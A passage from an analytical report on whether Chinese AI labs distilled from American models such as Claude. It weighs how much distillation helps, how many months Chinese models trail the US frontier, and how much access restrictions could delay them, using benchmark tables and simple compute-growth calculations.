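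The amount of useful text was probably much smaller than either estimate. A coding assistant resends the earlier conversation with each request, so adding up whole exchanges counts the same text many times. Most of Claude's reasoning is also hidden. But even at only 1,000 tokens of new, readable text per exchange, the 16.4 million exchanges attributed to the two labs would contain about 16 billion tokens, four times what the R1 distillation needed.

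Not all of that text would become training data. According to Interconnects, most distillation is rather benign and uses a strong model to process and refine data the developer already has. A lab may buy many tokens to get a few good ones.

The effect of DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges is harder to judge. Interconnects expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and guessed that a small team had collected them without most of the company knowing. But at the exchange length Interconnects assumed, they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, almost as much as the R1 distillation used. Some were for grading and for rewriting politically sensitive questions. The rest could still have helped with a narrow skill, which takes little data.

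*Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (2026) describes student models that learned to search the web from records of Moonshot's Kimi K3 doing the same. A student trained on 2,200 records answered 63.6% of a set of difficult search questions correctly, and one trained on 7,611 records answered 66.4%. More than tripling the data added less than three points, and even that gain could be due to chance, since each student had only three test runs. If other skills behave similarly, a cap that cuts a distiller's traffic by two thirds may only slightly weaken the model it trains.

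Money is not much of an obstacle either. Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000 and 400 billion would cost $20 million, which is 1% of the $2 billion that Moonshot raised in May 2026. Readable text would cost more because customers also pay for hidden reasoning, but resellers charge less than the official price.

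### What R1's students learned

The best public evidence on how well ability transfers comes from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its R1 model. Epoch AI compares four of them with R1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Model sizes are given in active parameters, the parameters used to process any one token.

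| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, a student with 7 billion active parameters came within five points of R1. On GPQA, which depends more on knowledge, the same student was 22 points behind, and the smallest student did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. How much distillation appears to copy into a small model therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

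Epoch AI tried to convert such results into savings in computing power. The R1 students needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with equal scores on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. Epoch AI finds the size of this difference suspicious and doesn't treat either figure as typical, so it also looked at models tested on a wider range of tasks.

Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert worked on, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation saved. OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from larger ones, and they plausibly have several times fewer parameters. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse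 on some other tests.

Epoch AI concludes from this that distillation can probably reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several. It calls the evidence weak, partly because savings in tokens and parameters don't convert neatly into savings in compute. It also warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

A saving of this size would help a follower but wouldn't close the gap with the leaders. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made a follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would only shrink to about threefold.

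The R1 results also come from small student models with a much larger teacher, while the followers that American companies worry about train very large models of their own. A large model has the capacity to learn more of the teacher's abilities, but it also starts out more capable, so it has less to gain from each answer.

### Learning without a teacher

Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, which he says also distills from other models, argued in June 2026 that people greatly exaggerate what distillation does for Chinese labs. In his account, distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. Developers use it in "mid-training", when the model trains on carefully selected text, and in the supervised fine-tuning that follows. The big jumps in ability come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Because a model has to learn from its own attempts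 at that point, losing access to Claude wouldn't disrupt this stage much.

The starting point still matters because a model can't learn from problems it never solves. DeepSeek's method compares 16 attempts at a question, and the model learns nothing if all of them fail. If a model solves a certain kind of task once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of its groups of 16 will contain a success. If examples from Claude raise its success rate to 5%, 56% of the groups will contain one, and the model will learn far more from the same amount of compute.

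A follower could get those examples without Claude. Millidge suggests that the follower have its own model try each task many times, fine-tune the model on the successes, and repeat. At one success per 1,000 attempts, collecting 2,000 good examples would take 2 million attempts. That is wasteful but feasible, since a large reinforcement learning run can involve tens of millions of attempts. The method fails on tasks where the model's chance of success is practically zero. A stronger teacher is most valuable for those tasks, which at the frontier tend to be new ones that only one or two closed models can do.

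Millidge's main evidence is R1-Zero, which learned without example answers and still came within two points of the finished R1 on the AIME. But DeepSeek found flaws in R1-Zero, which sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning, and Millidge admits that training this way was less efficient.

R1-Zero also had some exposure to rivals' outputs, because the web pages used to pretrain its base model contained answers from OpenAI's models. Millidge raises a similar doubt about a recent Microsoft model that supposedly learned to reason from scratch, since reasoning traces are now widespread on the internet. A program can check an AIME answer instantly, so R1-Zero is weaker evidence about work that takes hours and has no single right result.

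A developer can also use a rival's model as a judge in reinforcement learning. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that this makes distillation more important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Lambert disagrees strongly. In a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand, *Open models recap*, he said that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used roughly 20 to 40 million attempts in its final run. Having Fable grade them all would be "insanely expensive" and slow, he said, and might work no better than a judge the lab built itself.

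A lab with Moonshot's funding could afford Fable's verdicts. If Fable wrote 2,000 tokens for each of 30 million verdicts, including its hidden reasoning, the output would cost $3 million. Reading the attempts would cost more, perhaps several times more for long coding tasks. Speed is a stronger objection than price, because thousands of expensive chips might sit idle while they waited for a distant API. A lab could avoid the wait by buying a smaller batch of verdicts and training its own judge on them, as DeepSeek did with V3's verdicts. Thompson is therefore right that a rival can help at this stage, but the lab may need only one purchase instead of constant access.

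### Other sources of examples

Millidge thinks Chinese labs distill from American models mainly because it is cheap. American labs get much of their training data by paying experts in fields such as mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning, usually through companies like Scale, Surge and Mercor. Millidge describes this as distilling from humans. China has plenty of experts too, and its labs could hire them if they lost access to American models, though this would be slower and more expensive.

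The Chinese market for outside data has started to grow. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese labs in April 2026, they were surprised by how little outside data the labs seemed to buy, but by July they were hearing of new Chinese companies that sold it. Brand warned that the labs may not have told them everything. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes the Chinese data industry as still far behind Anthropic's billion-dollar budgets.

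Chinese labs may also buy the same data as American ones, only later. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats private claims by people in the industry in Beijing that a frontier lab might pay about $10 million for a set of expert answers that the seller couldn't offer to anyone else for a month or two. Chinese labs would then buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. Some called this more effective than distillation, while others described labs that did both. The claims are anonymous and unverified, but if they are true, part of the apparent gain from distillation comes from legal purchases that no API restriction can prevent.

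Other followers' models are the most obvious substitute. Fortune gives the prices of several. The last column shows the cost of 20 billion output tokens, the amount used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

| Teacher | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $1,000,000 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $300,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $88,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $17,400 |

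All of these except Fable are open-weight models, which a lab with enough chips can also run itself. Developers outside China already train on data generated by such models. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, the model it released in July 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models of up to 375 billion parameters. It reports that the developers used mainly Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, to write the tasks and example solutions for fine-tuning.

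Researchers haven't been able to show that a better teacher model produces a better student. Lambert says the best open collection of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small Qwen model. Many people have tried replacing its answers with those of much stronger models, but the students didn't improve as expected. Nobody knows why, though the students may have been trained on so much Qwen text earlier that other styles don't suit them. Lambert says he doesn't know whether even Claude's full reasoning traces would make an Olmo model smarter.

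This puzzle counts against the idea that followers need the best closed model as a teacher. It may apply less to Moonshot or Alibaba, which can redo the earlier stages of training to suit the data. Lambert assumes that Chinese labs have found unpublished ways to make distillation work.

Open models are also not fully independent substitutes. If Kimi K3 learned some of its skills from Claude, a lab that distills K3 benefits indirectly from Claude. A single lab that lost access to Claude could switch to K3 immediately. If every Chinese lab lost access, K3 would remain available, but its successors and the models distilled from them might improve more slowly.

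A follower's own models have less of this weakness. Moonshot's earlier report *Kimi K2* (Bai et al., 2025) describes a large system for generating practice tasks in tool use, followed by reinforcement learning. According to a set of research notes on *Kimi K3*, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialized versions of K3, then distilled them into a single model, which made its own attempts while the specialists guided it. This kind of training usually relies on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which a lab can get from its own models but not from Claude.

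Together, these substitutes probably cover most of what a large lab needs in mathematics and ordinary coding, but less of what it needs in areas where a closed model has just pulled ahead. This fits Lambert's estimate that a Chinese lab can use samples from OpenAI or Anthropic to get started in a niche where those companies excel, and gain "a few months on a specific domain".

### The claim that distillation is the core

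The three US agencies see distillation as far more important. According to CyberScoop, their September 2026 advisory describes these campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI. If that is right, a follower that lost access to American models would struggle to replace them.

The models and methods that the advisory lists bear on whether distillation took place. They don't show how much better it made any model.

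The agencies' figure of billions of tokens is consistent with either view. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, but more than twice the number needed to distill R1. To call distillation the core of a lab's work, the agencies would need to know what share of the lab's fine-tuning examples came from American models and how its model would have performed without them, and they published neither.

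The labs' behavior is better evidence of the value of distilled data than the volume they collect. Companies don't run thousands of disposable accounts and risk sanctions for useless data. But at a few million dollars a year, distillation would be worth doing even for a modest gain, so their persistence doesn't show that they depend on it.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar claim about R1 in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, saying that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create it. He cited a DeepSeek paper that describes using external data to improve the model. But external data needn't come from a rival's API, and DeepSeek denies that R1 learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Given R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a teacher model can also explain little of R1's performance, at least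 in mathematics.

Lambert, by contrast, argues that distilled data isn't enough by itself. If distillation were what made GLM or Kimi good, other developers could easily catch up by distilling those models, and they haven't. A developer also needs a strong base model and a working system for reinforcement learning, which few have. But Moonshot may still have needed distilled data to do as well as it did.

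A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with answers from a closed rival and once without, keeping everything else the same. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a test, because a lab would have to reveal how it got the rival's reasoning.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, K3 beat two of the best American models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a comparison of front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see). On July 22, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). He didn't publish the information.

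Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so it had little time to collect answers from the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model came out on June 9 and that the US government placed export controls on it on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Moonshot therefore had about 18 days in which it could have collected answers, three in June and 15 in July.

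*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic post by Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who wrote that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. This is a good answer to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months to design and pretrain, and Moonshot must have done nearly all of that before Fable's release.

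This argument is a poor answer to the narrower charge that Moonshot added some of Fable's answers near the end. Xian left out the three days in June, and Moonshot could have used answers collected then for a month before the launch. On their busiest day, the operators that Anthropic linked to Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges. At that rate, with 1,000 useful tokens per exchange, Moonshot could have gathered about 9 billion tokens in the three days before the suspension.

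Training on that much text is also quick. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, gives the model 104 billion active parameters. The calculation for 9 billion tokens is

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.6 × 10²¹ operations

A thousand modern chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about four hours to do the job. At a tenth of that speed, they would need less than two days.

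Fitting the answers into K3's training would have been harder. Moonshot fine-tuned K3 before it trained the nine specialists, so adding examples to that first stage would have meant repeating weeks of reinforcement learning. Moonshot could instead have added a round of fine-tuning at the end, as the *K2-Horizon* developers did with three of their models, or used Fable to grade attempts during the final weeks. None of this was impossible in the time available, but engineers would have had to filter the answers, test the result and make sure that the late addition hadn't damaged other skills, all while preparing a launch.

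Older versions of Claude are more plausible teachers than Fable. Anthropic says Moonshot made 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, and Fable was unavailable for most of that period. The essay *Moonshot's Red Queen* points out that K3 still answers to the name Claude. Brand explains that models pick up such habits in supervised fine-tuning, so K3 probably saw examples written by Claude at that stage. The habit doesn't show which version of Claude wrote them, or whether Moonshot bought them or found them in someone else's dataset.

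Observers who accept that Moonshot distilled Claude still disagree about how much the distillation helped. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled" and says it probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. He also thinks many of its gains come from its size, which exceeds that of any earlier open model. Interconnects argues that distillation from closed American models contributed at most "to a relatively small degree".

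Moonshot's technical report says that changes to the model's design, along with better training methods and data, made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into ability. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* attributes the gain to design changes, which distillation can't supply. But Moonshot's figure also includes the effect of better data, some of which could have come from Claude.

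K3's results fit more than one explanation. Its win over Fable in front-end coding suggests Moonshot had another good source of training for that skill, although student models sometimes surpass their teachers. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot admitted K3 had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that does better on tests than in daily use may have learned from a rival's answers, as Epoch AI warns, but it may also have had too much reinforcement learning on problems that resemble the tests.

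Stan (2026), in *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*, reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Those chips could be a competing explanation for K3's quality. If Moonshot had thousands of the best American chips, it would have needed less help from Claude to build a model as good as K3.

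## How many months followers trail the frontier

Published estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in July 2026 range from a couple of weeks to eleven months. The estimates use different definitions of "behind" and different tests.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier.

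Suppose the best model scores 160 on some scale and the follower's scores 150. If the frontier has been rising by 15 points a year, it was at 150 eight months ago, so the backward-looking lag is eight months. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it needs twelve months to reach 160, so the forward-looking lag is twelve months. The two lags are equal only if the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same speed.

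When the follower reaches 160, twelve months will have passed since the frontier passed that score. Today's forward-looking lag is therefore a forecast of a future backward-looking lag. Most published figures are backward-looking, so they require no forecast. But someone who wants to know when other developers will match a model with dangerous hacking skills needs the forward-looking figure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

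Comparing models released years apart is difficult because a typical benchmark is useful for only one to three years, according to Epoch AI, before the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. It works out which benchmarks are harder by looking at models that have taken several of them. A model's expected score on each one is roughly

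expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%) and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the observed scores, and C becomes the model's ECI.

On an invented benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.2, a model with capability 150 scores 50%, one with 160 scores 88%, and one with 170 scores 98%. The first ten-point gain in capability adds 38 percentage points to the score, and the next adds only 10. Two models can therefore score almost the same on an easy test even when one is far more capable.

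The index still depends on which benchmarks go into it. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on a version limited to software engineering.

### Seven months on average

By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

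The figure depends on which American model the lag is measured from. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 139 in January 2025, above OpenAI's o1-mini (137), released 4.3 months earlier, but below o1 (143), released 1.1 months earlier. R1's lag was therefore between 1.1 and 4.3 months. Epoch AI's minimum of four months is consistent with measuring from o1-mini.

The lag also grows whenever followers release nothing better. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.3 in July 2025, about three months after OpenAI's o3 had passed that level. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek then released three more large models between September and December, all scoring between 144.6 and 145.3. When the last of them came out, o3 was seven and a half months old, so the lag had more than doubled.

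Epoch AI guesses that the lag has stayed fairly steady over the years because the difference in computing power has too. But Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that China may be falling further behind.

### Kimi K3 on two scales

Shortly after Moonshot announced K3, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated the model's lag in several ways. The "nearest models" figures come from the release dates of the American models just above and below K3. The "trend line" figures come from comparing smooth lines through many releases, so one unusually good or bad model matters less.

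| Measure | Months |
|---|---|
| Backward, Artificial Analysis index, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Backward, Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Backward, preliminary ECI, nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Backward, preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward, Moonshot's trend to Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6 |
| Forward, China's overall trend to Claude Mythos Preview | 11 |

The testing company Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its index to agents and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths. K3 ranked between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old, on the index. scaling01 thinks this index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

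The ECI estimate draws on a different mix of tests, including advanced mathematics, factual recall and chess puzzles. K3's estimated score of 155.5 put it between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, two OpenAI models from February and March 2026.

K3's abilities are very uneven. The Decoder reports that it scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models came close to 90%. In front-end coding, where people vote for the better of two results, K3 led Fable 5 by 1,679 points to 1,631. On the usual scale for such ratings, it would win about 57% of direct comparisons. Any single estimate of K3's lag therefore averages over skills in which it leads and skills in which it is far behind.

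K3 did better on the tests that Moonshot itself chose. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, which would suggest no lag. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics in the set.

The ECI figure is a rough, unofficial estimate that scaling01 calculated from early results published by Epoch AI and Moonshot. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the interval covers almost four months of progress.

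Ryan Fedasiuk, who wants sanctions for distillation fraud, concluded that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that he thought K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, and the article puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Fedasiuk's conclusion fits the Artificial Analysis index much better than the ECI. Mowshowitz notes that K3's unofficial ECI score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which suggests that K3 is a good model that arrived on schedule.

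Percentages can make the gap look even smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. K3's estimated ECI is also about 3%, or 4.5 points, below Fable 5's score of 160, but the frontier normally takes almost four months to gain that much.

### The forward-looking gap to Mythos

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on April 7, 2026. scaling01 estimated the model's ECI at 161 by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. Moonshot's models have been gaining 13.8 points a year, and on that trend they would reach 161 on December 23, 2026. That is 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's release, with a 90% interval of 7.1 to 10.6 months. On the trend for China as a whole, Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the release.

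Mythos Preview has no effect on K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 still scored well below Mythos Preview and scaling01 compared K3 only with the American models nearest to it in score. This is the main reason K3 could be about five months behind on the backward-looking measure and nearly nine on the forward-looking one.

### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier overall (CAISI, 2026).

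CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have published a joint assessment of K3 that covers only hacking skills. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

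The two institutes didn't convert these results into months, and the lag can't be calculated from the size of the difference alone. For example, if American models went from step 17 to step 28 within four months, a follower at step 17 would be only four months behind. The institutes also ran only some of their tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from the Chrome test alone.

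Other tests do measure the lag in hacking skills in months. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found recent open models, including Zhipu's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint assessment. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills.

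### The position in December 2026

American models have moved well ahead of K3 since July. In November, Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, above GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

The first Astra had 166 points when Lee wrote about it, so Epoch AI has since revised its score by three points. At 14 points a year, that is about two and a half months of progress. Small differences in the lag therefore mean little, even with official scores.

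If K3 were still the best Chinese model, the backward-looking lag would now be nine to ten months, because the American models closest to it date from February and March. The true figure is probably lower. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on November 23 and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size, according to The Business Times. Its larger GLM-5.5, planned for November, has not come out. Six to ten months seems a reasonable range for the current lag, though GLM-5.4 may have shortened it.

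The forward-looking lag has probably grown more. If Moonshot continues to gain 13.8 points a year, it will reach Fable 5.2's score in early December 2027, almost 13 months after Anthropic released the model. This projection extends the trend much further than the data can support, but it shows how much a jump at the frontier can add to the lag. The American frontier gained about 18 points between early February and November, roughly 1.7 times its usual pace.

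### What distorts the measured lag

Release dates don't show when a developer first had a model. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on February 24, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date would lengthen Moonshot's forward-looking lag from 8.6 months to ten. Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before announcing it, so the correction depends on which side waits longer. scaling01 thinks American labs wait longer, and that their more thorough safety testing could add a month to the true lag.

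Tuning a model to popular benchmarks raises its scores faster than its usefulness, which can make the lag look shorter. New or private tests are harder to prepare for, which may be one reason K3 looked weaker on some of them. American models have this weakness too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried both models on Epoch AI's own tasks and found that they fell short of the standard the organization expects of its employees. Tuning therefore makes the measured lag too short only if followers do more of it than leaders.

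Size matters because a developer can raise a model's score by making it bigger. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 estimates, based on a remark by Cursor's chief executive, that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. If that is right, K3 has nearly twice as many parameters as Opus 4.8, which it beat on most of Moonshot's benchmarks. K3 came second to Fable 5 on a test of office work, but Artificial Analysis found that it took almost an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. A country with few chips could run fewer copies of such a model, a disadvantage that a lag in months doesn't measure.

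### Why the lag can't show what distillation contributed

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the abilities of Chinese models into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data and those that come from the United States. The American part includes distillation, but also smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage and returning researchers. The lag reflects all of these together. Imagine two followers that each trail by seven months. Without distillation, one would trail by eight months and the other by 13, but their measured lags are identical.

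Followers can also catch up by working out the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how quickly ideas spread.

The history of the lag is also hard to interpret. US agencies say the Chinese distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024. If the lag has stayed roughly constant since then, distillation may have achieved little, or it may have kept Chinese labs from falling further behind as American spending rose.

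scaling01 looked for a sudden acceleration instead and found that Chinese labs had gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain this. But it is also easier to catch up than to lead, and the index rewards skills that respond well to reinforcement learning. scaling01 had also picked the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, and didn't consider the method a good one.

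tilmanr and Schaeffer would rather know what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. A follower that depended on their models would soon slow down too, while an independent one would keep catching up. Both could have the same lag today.

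## How many months the restrictions could add

In late 2026, access restrictions probably set a large Chinese lab back by one or two months, compared with letting it freely buy American models' answers. The delay might reach four or five months if every American provider blocked distillation and the substitutes were poor. These figures come from a simple calculation with uncertain inputs. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for the restrictions alone, and the closest published figures also include the effect of chip controls.

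### Published estimates

The largest figure comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and also kept Chinese labs from using smuggled chips and foreign data centers. It estimated that the American lead in May was "at least several months". In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, China would match American labs' 2028 models only in 2029 or 2030.

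Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at this range or how much of it depends on distillation. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would be 5 to 17 months longer than that average. Most of the increase would probably come from tighter chip controls. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient and cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends.

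Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months, which again combines the effects of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. Epoch AI has already recorded longer lags, of up to 14 months.

US officials haven't said how many months the restrictions could add. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in September that labs that distill on an industrial scale have "significantly shorter" development timelines. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, a US official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

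The timing doesn't fit the official's claim very well. According to SCSP, Chinese models trailed by roughly 26 ECI points in September 2023 and by only about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The agencies date the campaigns to "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing seems to have happened before they began, unless earlier distillation went unnoticed. The gap widened to about 9 points by November 2025 and was 5 points in a later comparison, with Kimi K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163.

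That last change, from 9 points to 5, equals about three and a half months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. If distillation caused most of it, Chinese labs gained roughly two to three and a half months from distillation in that period. They may have gained more, because the gap might have grown without distillation. SCSP warns that benchmark data alone can't separate Chinese labs' own progress from what they gained by distillation.

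Lambert's guess of "a few months on a specific domain" comes closest to isolating the effect of distillation, but it covers only one domain, not a whole model. In *America First*, mtslive cites researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of how much different factors contributed to Kimi K3, but doesn't know how confident Leech would be in it. The post also suggests measuring what proportion of each non-American model's abilities comes from public American models. That measurement would settle much of this dispute.

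### From lost compute to months

Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times as far. This guess can be turned into months. Suppose distillation multiplies the value of a follower's compute by m, and restrictions reduce this to n. Suppose also that the follower's effective compute (the amount it has, multiplied by how efficiently it uses it) grows by a factor of g each year. The time it needs to make up the loss is then

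months withheld = 12 × ln(m/n) / ln(g)

If m is 3 and g is 10, restrictions that remove the entire benefit (n = 1) cause a delay of 5.7 months. Restrictions that only reduce the benefit from 3 to 2.5 (n = 2.5) cause a delay of just under one month.

The growth rate of 10 is only a round number. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers of leading models were increasing their training compute four to five times a year. It also estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, with a range of 7-fold to 26-fold.

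Both estimates describe leading developers before 2025, and followers may differ, but the current lag gives a similar answer. If distillation shrank MiniMax and Zhipu's compute disadvantage from tenfold to about 3.3-fold, effective compute would have to grow about eightfold a year for the remaining gap to equal the average lag of seven months. This is only a rough check because it assumes that compute explains the whole lag.

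The table shows how many months a follower would lose if the entire benefit of distillation disappeared.

| Benefit of distillation (m) | g = 3 | g = 7 | g = 13 | g = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 times | 7.6 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 times | 12.0 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 6 times | 19.6 | 11.0 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

The sixfold benefit in the last row is the upper limit that Epoch AI derived from Olmo 3. The column for g = 3 describes a follower that gets no additional chips and improves only through better methods. It would need a year to make up for a threefold loss. Chip controls can therefore make distillation more valuable to a lab, because the lab can't make up for a loss by buying more chips.

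Chip restrictions can also make distillation less valuable. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a student model's abilities depend on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much compute it has for training. Anthropic similarly argues that Chinese labs need a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively. A lab with too few chips might have billions of tokens of Claude's answers and be unable to make full use of them.

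### What the restrictions remove

The table gives D, the delay in months if a follower lost all access and found no replacement. Restrictions would add D × s × (1 − r) months, where s is the share of access they stop and r is the share of the loss that the follower recovers elsewhere. The next table assumes a threefold benefit and growth of 13 times a year. Results for growth of 26 and 7 times a year are in brackets. The values of s and r are judgments, since nobody has measured either.

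| Situation | s | r | Benefit left (n) | Months withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs evade most restrictions | 20% | 50% | 2.7 | 0.5 (0.4 to 0.7) |
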